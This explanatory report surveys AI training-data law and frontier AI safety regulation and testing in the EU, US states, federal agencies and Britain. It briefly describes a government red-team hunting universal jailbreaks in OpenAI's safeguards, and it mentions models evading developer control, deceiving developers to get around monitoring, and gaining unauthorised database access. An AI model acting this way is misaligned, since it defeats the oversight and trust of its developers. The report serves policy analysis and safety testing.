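The forum user would gain most from the bill because it has no exemption for public information. California's privacy law has such an exemption, which leaves her post unprotected. The newspaper would gain less, because the right to sue belongs to individuals.

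National Law Review's *Senators Introduce Legislation to Curb Use of Personal Data and Copyrighted Works* (2025) objects that the bill would make the fair use defence "meaningless". Fair use is a defence to copyright infringement, and the bill would create a different claim. If a crawl picked up personal details of 10 million people and all of them sued, the developer would owe at least $10 billion. Nobody could collect 10 million consents for pages written years ago by people who have since changed their email addresses, so in practice the bill would end training on the open web. The bill also covers uses other than AI training and has no exception for journalism, so read literally, it would require a biographer to get the subject's permission. Courts would presumably narrow that requirement under the First Amendment.

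Blumenthal argues for private lawsuits on the grounds that people cannot rely on "government enforcement alone" (quoted by Hawley's office in *Hawley, Blumenthal Unveil Bipartisan Bill Empowering Working Americans to Sue Big Tech*). His argument has some support from Europe, where a court in Rome annulled the Italian regulator's fine against OpenAI.

The Senate sent the bill to its Judiciary Committee in July 2025. Like the TRAIN Act, it lapses when the current Congress ends in January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

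### Payment without individual consent

Two kinds of scheme would spare developers from asking millions of copyright owners individually for permission. In collective licensing, owners authorise one organisation to sell licences on their behalf, as songwriters do for radio play, and an owner who dislikes the terms can stay out. Under a mandatory licence, owners cannot refuse the use of their work and have only a right to be paid.

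In December 2025 a committee of India's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade proposed a mandatory licence that would let developers train on any copyrighted work to which they had lawful access. In return, developers would pay a share of their revenue from the resulting systems to a new non-profit body, which would distribute the money to creators. The committee published the proposal for consultation, and India would have to change its copyright law to adopt it. Nasscom, India's technology trade body, dissented and asked for a copyright exception with an opt-out, much like the EU's. The committee answered that an opt-out does little for small creators, who cannot check whether developers respect it.

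In a resolution of March 2026, the European Parliament rejected a global licence that would let developers train on everything for a flat fee, and favoured voluntary collective licences for each creative sector. It also asked the European Commission to look into payment for works that developers had already used. The resolution is not binding, and only the Commission can propose an EU law.

Giella lists collective and compulsory licensing among the options for the US Congress that meets in 2027. Collective licensing has an extra legal problem in the United States, because rival publishers that agree on a joint price may violate antitrust law.

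What owners receive depends on how the pool is divided. Suppose that the developers in a scheme earn $50 billion a year from their models and pay in 1% of it, or $500 million, and that owners have registered 100 million works with an average length of 2,000 words. These figures are invented but not absurd. If a tenth of the pool is spent on administration, $450 million is left. An equal split would pay $4.50 a year for each work, and a split by length would pay 0.225 cents a word.

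| Item | Words | Equal split | Split by length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum post | 150 | $4.50 | $0.34 |
| News article | 800 | $4.50 | $1.80 |
| Novel | 90,000 | $4.50 | $202.50 |
| Newspaper archive (3 million articles) | 2.4 billion | $13.5 million | $5.4 million |

The newspaper could hire journalists with its share, but the novelist would receive only about $200. Raising the rate from 1% to 5% would increase the novelist's share to about $1,000. Paying $500 for every work would require $50 billion, the developers' entire revenue.

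An equal split also rewards anyone who registers many short items, including ones written by a chatbot, and a split by length rewards padding. It would be fairer to pay according to how much each work improved the model, but nobody can measure that reliably for 100 million works. The best argument for a scheme like this is that most of these owners now receive nothing, and no developer would negotiate with each of them over $1.80.

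### Signals that a crawler can read

A robots.txt file is not much use to an owner who wants a page to appear in search results and stay out of training data, particularly if one crawler collects for both. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, set up a working group in early 2025 to design a signal about use. The group missed its original target of August 2025. In its drafts from that year, a site could write:

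```
User-agent: *
Allow: /
Content-Usage: train-ai=n
```

This permits every crawler to fetch every page and asks all of them not to train AI on what they fetch. The signal would travel as follows:

1. The owner puts the line in robots.txt, or sets the server to send it in the header that accompanies each page. With a header, one photograph on a site can carry a different preference from the rest.
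2. The crawler reads the preference when it collects the page.
3. The crawler's operator stores the preference next to the copy. If it skips this step, the preference disappears as soon as the text joins a larger dataset.
4. Before training, the developer removes every copy marked "n".

An outsider can observe only the first two steps, because the last two happen inside the company.

Really Simple Licensing (RSL), a standard that a group of publishers and technology companies launched in September 2025, lets website owners set terms for the use of their work as well as refuse crawlers. A line in robots.txt points to a file in which the owner can ask for attribution, a subscription, a fee for each crawl or a fee each time a model uses the work in an answer. Reddit, Yahoo and Medium were among RSL's first supporters.

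In July 2025, Cloudflare began testing a way to collect such fees. When a crawler requests a page, Cloudflare's server replies with the code 402, "Payment Required", and a price. If the crawler accepts the price, it sends the request again with its agreement to pay, and Cloudflare charges the crawler's operator and pays the site. Crawlers identify themselves with a cryptographic signature, which is much harder to fake than a name sent as plain text.

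A developer can technically ignore a preference or a licence file. It may obey because it fears bad publicity or, in the EU, because a machine-readable refusal can remove the protection of the text-and-data-mining exception. Charging for access blocks crawlers that do not pay, but a developer can often get the same text elsewhere, from Common Crawl or from a site that copied the article.

Blackburn's draft would give one kind of signal legal force in the United States. It would require makers of creative software to let users attach provenance information, a machine-readable record of where a work came from. A company could not knowingly train a commercial AI system on a work with such a record unless the owner had given express, informed consent, even if the record contained no refusal. Owners could sue violators for damages.

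Some researchers and archivists worry that signals and charges will shut them out of the web along with AI companies. The IETF's approach partly addresses this by letting a site refuse training while allowing other uses, but a site owner in a hurry may block everything.

### Leaving it to courts and contracts

The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a set of recommendations to Congress, appeared two days after Blackburn's draft and contradicts it on fair use. The administration believes that training on copyrighted material is lawful, but acknowledges that others disagree and wants the courts to decide. It asks Congress not to do anything that would influence the courts' decision.

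It does invite Congress to consider letting owners negotiate payment collectively without antitrust liability, as long as the law does not address "when or whether such licensing is required". This would remove an obstacle for publishers but would not give them much bargaining power, because a developer that expects to win on fair use has little reason to pay for permission. In July 2025, President Trump had already called paying for every article and book "not doable", according to TheWrap.

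In the same framework, the White House asks Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" and to stop states from regulating AI development. Depending on its wording, the resulting law could override California's disclosure law. The one exception to the general reluctance to regulate data is that the White House wants Congress to confirm that existing limits on collecting children's data apply to model training.

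In September, the Justice Department filed in support of OpenAI. Insurance Journal's *US Government Backs OpenAI in New York Times Copyright Case* (2026) reports that this appears to be the first time the government has taken a position in the AI training cases. The department based its interest in the case on the president's orders to keep the United States dominant in AI. It also criticized the reasoning that would help authors most, calling the *Kadrey* court's treatment of market harm "deeply flawed", according to IPWatchdog's *DOJ Sides with OpenAI, Warns Obstacles to AI Development Threaten National Security* (2026).

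There is a decent argument for leaving fair use to judges. In *Bartz*, Judge Alsup could rule separately on training, scanning and piracy, while Blackburn's draft gives one answer for every kind of AI. But courts are slow, and they decide only the cases that people can afford to bring and choose not to settle. A novelist without a publisher's lawyers has to wait for somebody else's lawsuit, which may settle, as *Bartz* did. Private contracts also favor owners with large archives.

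### Would licensing favour the largest developers?

Opponents of licensing often say that only the richest companies could afford it, and for individually negotiated deals this is largely right. OpenAI's 2024 agreement with News Corp was worth more than $250 million over five years, according to the *Wall Street Journal*, which News Corp owns. That is about $50 million a year, or 0.1% of a developer's revenue if it earns $50 billion a year and half if it earns $100 million. A publisher might charge the smaller company less, but both companies would still need lawyers for every deal, and an exclusive contract could shut the smaller one out.

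A royalty on revenue would instead charge developers in proportion to what they earn. At 1%, the large developer would pay $500 million and the small one $1 million, and both would get access to the same works without negotiating. Under India's proposal, a start-up that had not yet earned anything from its model would owe nothing, though a minimum fee would change that.

Consent rules probably favour companies that already have many users. Meta can ask everyone who opens Facebook for consent, while a new developer has no users to ask. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would still let Meta ask, though it would stop the company from locking out people who refuse.

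The burden of disclosure rules on small developers is harder to judge. The TRAIN Act would apply to developers of any size, so a team of ten could receive as many subpoenas as Google. But a small team that trained on a public, well-documented dataset could answer them by searching that dataset, and might find this easier than a large company with ten years of poorly labelled crawls would.

Any rule that applied only to future models would help the companies that had already trained on the open web. They would keep what their models had learned for free, while newcomers would have to pay for training data. Letting everyone use the data for free would avoid that unfairness, but newcomers would still need chips, which cost far more than most archives.

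## Which laws require safety tests before release, and who checks them?

Outside China, the main laws on the safety of frontier models are the EU AI Act and statutes in California, New York and Illinois. Only the EU Act directly requires developers to test their models for severe risks. The three state laws require large developers to publish and follow their own plans for assessing those risks. Illinois will also require a yearly outside audit from 2028. None of the four laws requires official permission to release a model, though Chinese authorities do assess some public AI services before launch.

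### Who has to comply

All four laws identify frontier models by how much computation the developer used to train them, counted in basic arithmetic operations. The EU Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros) poses "systemic risk", a risk of large-scale harm specific to the most capable models. The state laws set their threshold at 10²⁶, ten times as high. They place their heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", which must also have had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, counting affiliated companies. The EU Act has no revenue test.

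Computation is a crude measure of how dangerous a model is. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety code assumed it would apply to 5 to 15 companies. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could pass the EU threshold within a few years, and asked the Commission to update the threshold. It can also miss dangerous models, because a developer that has better data or trains on a stronger model's outputs may reach a dangerous capability with less computation. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the state's definitions every year, starting by January 2027.

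California's legislature wanted the revenue test to spare "smaller companies behind the frontier", but the test would also spare a start-up that had raised billions from investors and trained a model above 10²⁶ operations while having almost no sales. Such a company would not need a safety framework or have to publish any risk assessment. It would still have to publish basic facts about the model, such as its release date and intended uses, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

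### The European Union

Article 55 of the AI Act requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate the model using state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft and tampering.

Article 55 does not specify which tests to run or when. The safety and security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives that detail. In an explainer from that month, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure frontier models. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a provider that does not sign must show another way that it meets Article 55. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft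 and Amazon signed the Code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

The chapter covers four kinds of risk in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. A company that follows it would proceed like this:

1. It writes a safety framework that divides risks into tiers, explains how much risk it will accept and describes the safeguards each tier needs. It also estimates when its models will pass the highest tier they have reached so far.
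2. It confirms the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that the model meets the threshold, and at least two weeks before putting the model on the market.
3. It runs lighter tests throughout the model's life, at trigger points that it has chosen and justified, such as a certain amount of training computation.
4. Before putting the model on the market, it carries out a full assessment. It identifies the risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and assesses the model again.
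5. It reports what it has done to the AI Office.

The company therefore proposes its own limits, but it has to justify them to a regulator that can disagree.

Signatories must also have independent outside evaluators test the model. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page on Kris Yotam's wiki lists two exceptions: the company can show that the model is "similarly safe" to one that has already complied with the Code, or it cannot appoint a qualified evaluator. Either could excuse many releases, because developers often issue modest upgrades that resemble the previous model, and few organisations can test for dangers such as help with biological weapons. If a company skips the outside test because a new model performs much like the old one, it may miss a new danger that the comparison did not measure.

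The AI Office checks compliance. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers, request information, demand access to a model and order a recall, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The AI Office made its first formal requests that month, including a set about safety and security.

The EU's system is therefore the closest to drug approval, but a drug company must wait for approval, while an AI company can release its model unless the Commission intervenes. To intervene in time, the Commission needs staff who can read a technical assessment quickly and spot what is missing. In 2025, the safety chapter's drafters thought the AI Office's safety unit should grow to 100 people, and said it would have to pay far more and recruit faster to compete for experts.

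### California

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It concerns "catastrophic risk", which the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have done one of three things:

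- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The definition covers cyberattacks narrowly. If a criminal used a model to plan a cyberattack on hospitals and directed each step, the attack would arguably fall outside the definition because a human was supervising.

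The Act requires a large frontier developer to publish a framework on ten subjects, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, the security of its unreleased models and the risks of using models internally. The developer must follow the framework, but the framework only has to describe how the developer "approaches" each subject. A company could write that it hires outside assessors when it considers them useful, then release a model without hiring any and still comply.

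By the time it releases a new model, the company must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It can include this in a system card. The company may redact trade secrets and information that would endanger security, but must explain the redactions as far as it safely can.

Release means making the model available to a third party, so a company can use a model internally for months before this report is due. The Act separately requires the company to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use. The summary is due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company chooses.

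The company must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition excludes many alarming events. Theft of a model's weights, for example, would count only if it led to death or injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around monitoring would count if it happened outside a test designed to provoke it and showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

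Nobody outside the company has to verify these documents. The Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports, but the Act gives it no power to inspect a developer's records or test a model. The attorney general can sue a company that publishes false statements or ignores its own framework, and a court can impose a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The Act also protects staff who work on critical safety risks if they raise concerns with the attorney general or federal authorities, and large developers must give them an anonymous way to do so internally.

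*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the governor commissioned, based its recommendations on the phrase "trust but verify". It also recommended third-party audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, but the legislature left them out of SB 53.

### New York

New York's RAISE Act initially included an audit requirement but no longer does. MultiState reports that the bill as introduced would have required large developers to hire outside auditors and submit annual reports to the attorney general. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 also barred large developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing with lawmakers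 to amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026.

Amendments to New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* replaced its whole text with one modelled on California's SB 53. The amended act contains neither the audit duty nor the ban. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses California's thresholds and definition of catastrophic risk. Large developers must publish a framework, summarise their risk assessments by the time of release and report on internal use.

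New York is stricter in a few respects. The framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject. The developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, a period that can start as soon as it has good reason to believe one has happened. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

A large developer also may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file with a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The statement covers the company's addresses, owners and contacts, and the office does not judge whether the model is safe. A company that failed to file would face a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year.

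The office can also make rules, and it may consider requiring developers to report or publish more, such as fuller information after an incident. This power probably would not cover compulsory audits, especially since the legislature dropped them.

### Illinois

Illinois restored the audit requirement with SB 315, which passed the Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first state to require annual independent audits of large AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). In *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), the law firm Cooley describes the change as a move from transparency to verification.

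The Act starts on 1 January 2027, when large developers need a disclosure statement similar to New York's. The duties to have a framework and hire an auditor start a year later. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets out how an audit works:

1. The developer chooses an auditor with demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays the fee, which cannot depend on the findings.
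2. The auditor gets access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of the documents that the developer has published. The developer can insist that the auditor read sensitive material on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking.
3. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses its internal controls. The report must also cover the auditor's methods and any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it.
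4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.

This is a real audit, but the company writes much of the standard it is audited against. Suppose its framework requires tests for biological weapons risk only when a model scores above 90% on a biology exam, and the new model scores 88%. The auditor can confirm the score and report that the company complied, even if most biologists would have wanted the tests.

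The Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but none exist yet for frontier AI. Two auditors could reasonably disagree about how much evidence they need to conclude that a company followed its framework.

The auditor's independence is also limited. A developer can replace an auditor after an unfavourable report, so an auditor with few possible clients may hesitate to write one. Officials checking the auditor's work may not see all of it, because the developer can redact the copy it sends them. Still, the auditor will have seen the unredacted documents, which no outsider has a right to see under the California or New York law.

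### The four laws compared

The table compares the duties of a large developer.

| | EU: AI Act and Code | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | August 2025; enforcement powers since August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit from 2028 |
| Developers covered | Over 10²⁵ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations and $500m revenue | Over 10²⁶ operations and $500m revenue | Over 10²⁶ operations and $500m revenue |
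| Assessment before release | Model tests and a full risk assessment | Whatever the developer's framework promises | Whatever the developer's framework promises | Whatever the developer's framework promises, from 2028 |
| Who sets the standard | The Act and the Code; the developer proposes risk limits | The developer | The developer; the state can add reporting rules | The developer |
| Who verifies | The AI Office; outside evaluators, with exceptions | Nobody routinely | Nobody routinely | An outside auditor each year from 2028 |
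| Who can stop a release | The Commission can restrict or recall a model | Nobody under the Act | Nobody on safety grounds | Nobody on safety grounds |
| Maximum penalty | €15m or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m | $1m, then $3m |

### Two releases

A hypothetical San Francisco company, Larkspur, earned $2 billion last year and has trained a model using 3 × 10²⁶ operations. It sells to customers in all four places and has signed the EU's safety chapter. It plans to release the model on 10 December 2026.

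For the European launch, Larkspur has to complete a full risk assessment and involve outside evaluators, unless an exception applies. It reports to the AI Office and can go ahead if it hears nothing. It could also launch in the United States first and in Europe later, since the EU's duties depend on when the model reaches the European market.

In California, Larkspur needs a published framework and must post its risk summaries by 10 December. If it had assessed the risks, its reports to the state should already cover internal use of the model. New York requires no safety report on this release because the RAISE Act doesn't take effect for another three weeks. Illinois doesn't require one either. From 1 January, Larkspur will need a disclosure statement in each of these two states to keep operating the model there.

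Larkspur releases its next model on 1 March 2028. The European and Californian steps are much the same as for its previous model, unless lawmakers have changed the rules by then. New York now also requires a framework and a report, though Larkspur can probably reuse most of what it wrote for California.

Illinois now requires developers to retain an auditor annually, but the Act does not link the audit to any release, so Larkspur does not have to finish it before releasing its model on 1 March. If Larkspur hires an auditor in September and receives the report on 15 December, it has until 14 January 2029 to publish a redacted copy. By then, the public will have been using the model for more than ten months.

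If the auditor finds that Larkspur skipped a test its framework required, the Illinois attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation. That is 0.05% of Larkspur's revenue, assuming it still earns $2 billion. The EU's limit for the same company would be $60 million. The auditor's finding might hurt Larkspur more than the fine, because customers and insurers could read about it. Nothing in the Act would take the model off the market.

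Larkspur could also have avoided the violation by changing its framework. Suppose it discovers in February 2028 that the new model has crossed a threshold that calls for expensive safeguards. All three state laws let it raise the threshold, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. If it makes the change on 20 February, it can release the model on 1 March and publish the explanation on 21 March. Journalists and rivals would notice a crude change, and the company could not lie about its reasons, but a plausible technical argument might be enough to justify the change.

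### Is "trust but verify" working?

The most favourable recent assessment of SB 53 is *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026). It argues that because AI changes so quickly, regulating early may entrench bad rules, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. According to the report, SB 53 offers a way out of this dilemma by making companies produce evidence that can inform later laws. The report calls SB 53 a "critical first step" and says that it should not be the last.

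This is a good argument for starting with disclosure, but it depends on reliable evidence. Singer and colleagues write that the approach empowers government bodies to verify companies' claims, but SB 53 gives those bodies little means of doing so, since they mostly receive summaries written by the companies. The report acknowledges part of the problem when it calls on California to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Its examples of recent incidents include models that gained unauthorised access to external databases. SB 53 would probably not require a report of such a break-in unless it caused death, injury or enormous damage, or the model had deceived its developer.

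The report's contributors know the subject well, but not all of them are detached from it. One has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group has moved to OpenAI.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law gives officials no emergency powers. If a developer's own report showed that a catastrophe was imminent, California could pass the report to other authorities but could not order the developer under SB 53 to shut the model down. The advocacy group wants any federal law to include that authority. Officials who misread the evidence could do a lot of damage with such a power, which is an argument for defining it tightly. Still, it is hard to see why a state would require warnings within 24 hours without giving anyone the power to act on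 them.

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, thinks the states have already gone too far. Its *AI Policy Contagion* argues that states copy each other's mandates before anyone knows whether they work. The example is a California rule requiring large platforms to label AI-generated content. Governor Gavin Newsom asked legislators to fix the rule before it took effect, but the idea had already spread to New York, Florida and Virginia.

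The Illinois law closely tracks the definitions, thresholds and structure of the California and New York laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). But the failure of content labels is weak evidence against safety frameworks, because catastrophic risk is a different problem. Copying can also help companies. A developer can write one framework and use it in all three states with small changes, even though Levi and colleagues call the state laws an emerging patchwork. A company with $500 million in revenue can manage the remaining differences, such as whether it has 15 days or 72 hours to report an incident. The Illinois audit is a bigger burden, and nobody yet knows what it will cost or what auditors will find.

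### The federal order against state laws

The United States has no federal law requiring safety tests for frontier models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests them under voluntary agreements with developers. The Trump administration opposes state laws that make up for the lack of a federal one. On 11 December 2025 the president signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify state laws it considered onerous. Under the order, states with such laws could lose some federal broadband money.

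An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Congress can override a state law by passing a federal one, and a court can strike it down if it conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. Hayden (2026) reports in *Patchwork or Consensus?* that two attempts in Congress to override state AI laws had failed by April 2026. The White House framework of March 2026, which the executive order had promised, asked Congress to try again. Hayden also reports that the administration named the RAISE Act among the laws it said made an override necessary.

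So far the order has not stopped states from passing frontier safety laws. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after it, and Illinois passed a stricter law the following year with support from both parties. The order may have discouraged other states, or made New York more willing to adopt California's milder text, but this is hard to establish because Hochul was also weighing industry lobbying and her own doubts. R Street thinks some states are getting around the order by combining frontier rules with protections for children online. The order exempted child safety laws from the federal override it proposed, which gave states a reason to do this.

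Many of the arguments for a single national standard are reasonable. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state, international and voluntary rules up to June 2026, notes that disagreements over definitions and scope can seem small but have often blocked legislation. A federal law could settle these disagreements, but it could also remove the country's only audit duty if it overrode state laws without including an equivalent.

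If Congress sets a standard without overriding state laws, a developer could comply with Illinois's SB 315 by following a federal rule that the state has approved as a substitute. Illinois may approve only a rule that requires independent audits at least substantially equivalent to those in SB 315.

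## What do governments and outside evaluators test by voluntary agreement?

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to report to the US Commerce Department on the training, the security of the model's weights and the results of adversarial tests. The order relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, so companies could be penalized for refusing to report, but they could release a model without waiting for the department to reply. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and federal testing has since depended on what developers agree to.

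### CAISI's agreements

Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first testing agreements in August 2024, with the Commerce Department body that later became CAISI. According to MeriTalk, CAISI has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

Under these agreements, developers let CAISI evaluate models before and after release. They frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement from NIST, CAISI's parent institute. These versions are useful because testers learn very little about what a model knows if it refuses every question about a pathogen, and a determined user may get past the refusals. Staff from other agencies can join in, and some of the work can take place in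 classified environments, where testers can use knowledge about weapons that a private evaluator should not have. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

These reviews are voluntary, although some websites call them mandatory. The Commerce Department refers to agreements and "voluntary product improvements", and it announced no passing score and no penalty for a developer that withdraws. A company that broke its agreement would annoy the government and lose the help of CAISI's testers.

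CAISI is also small, and its leadership has been unstable. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to AP's November report *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute is filling in. The agency also has a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Two former officials told AP that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear this will soften the agency's findings, while others think it might bring in more money.

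Outsiders can no longer judge the findings for themselves. In June, administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models, according to a *Wall Street Journal* story cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. AP found in November that CAISI was still not publishing. A developer can truthfully say that the government tested its model, but outsiders cannot check whether the testers found a problem or whether the developer fixed it.

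### The June order and the unpublished framework

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order that created a second route for government testing, led by the security agencies. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), describes a process like this:

1. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides, using a classified test of the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.
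2. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The aim is partly to let the operators of critical infrastructure strengthen their defences before attackers have the same tool.

In the order, the 30-day window comes before release to the trusted partners, although press reports often describe it as coming before public release. The order sets no minimum time between the two releases. The threshold concerns only cyber capabilities, so a model that was unusually good at biology but mediocre at hacking would not be covered.

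Under Section 3(c), the order cannot be read to authorize "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". The Next Web reported that developers can decline to take part without penalty. An earlier draft had a 90-day window, but Trump delayed signing it after industry objected, and the final version cut the window to 30 days. PPC Land calls the order's logic "structurally identical" to that of the review Trump had abolished. Both give officials a view of a model before its public release, but Biden required companies to submit reports, while Trump invites them to hand over the model.

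Agencies met the order's 60-day deadline for writing the detailed framework, but the White House declined to publish it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The following day officials went through it with a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Only companies that take part will get the details, and it is unclear who the trusted partners are, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* confirmed that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

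A few days later the non-profit Protect Democracy obtained 132 pages of records through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, the writer Gary Marcus (2026) judged that the records revealed the framework only "very partly". He also says the framework is for evaluating which frontier models "can be released", but this goes too far, because under the order a developer may release any of them.

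In practice, a developer might hesitate to refuse. In June the government put Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 under export controls, which effectively took them off the market, and then worked with the company on security before they became available again, according to Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. OpenAI worked closely with the government before it released GPT-5.6 in July, and Google gave officials early access to a cybersecurity model the same month. The June order did not legally require either company to do this, but both had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

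### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It fits on one page, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). The signatories promised four layers of control, which Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists:

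1. controls during training and deployment that track how models behave in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, and keep them from hacking;
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work and fixes them if they don't;
3. an outside auditor that independently checks the same thing;
4. an independent committee of the board that reads the audit reports and makes the company act on them.

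A regulator would want most of these. But the Accord has no enforcement mechanism, and Trump called it "morally binding". AP reports that his administration has not said how it will monitor compliance. If a company publicly and falsely claimed to have an auditor, the Federal Trade Commission, which is already investigating several AI companies, might have grounds for a deception case. If the company openly dropped the commitment instead, it would probably suffer only bad publicity.

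On 3 December the White House and the companies agreed on dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies are to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may be hired a month before those standards exist. The board committees "will aim to" review compliance by 31 January as well.

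### A British test of OpenAI's safeguards

The British government set up what is now the AI Security Institute in 2023. Like CAISI, it tests frontier models by agreement and cannot block a release. In one of its better-documented evaluations, which began in May 2025, it tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, both due out that summer.

OpenAI described the arrangement that September. It gave the testers prototypes of unreleased safeguards, versions of its models with certain protections removed, and the internal guidance its safety monitor followed. The testers could also read the monitor's reasoning, which showed them why an attack had failed and what to try next. Sometimes OpenAI switched off one safeguard so that they could attack another separately. An ordinary user has to get past all the safeguards at once without knowing which one stopped them.

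The testers looked for universal jailbreaks, which are methods that get a model to answer a range of dangerous questions. They sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. OpenAI responded to some by changing its software, and to others by changing how it enforced its policies or retraining the classifiers that detect dangerous requests. It then released both products.

This is about as well as voluntary testing can be expected to go. The institute saw things that no outsider could have demanded, and OpenAI acted on the institute's findings. But most of the public account comes from OpenAI, which also decided when the remaining weaknesses were small enough to go ahead.

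### Private evaluators

METR and Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, also depend on a developer's invitation. METR takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations but accepts free use of their models. OpenAI said in late 2025 that it offers to pay all its outside assessors, that some refuse, and that payment never depends on the results. Like an Illinois auditor, an assessor still depends on the developer to invite it back. Apollo also offers a product for monitoring AI agents, and developers are plausible customers.

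Outside evaluators often have little time to test a model. METR had about four weeks with GPT-5 before its release in August 2025. OpenAI's legal and communications staff also had to approve what METR published about the model.

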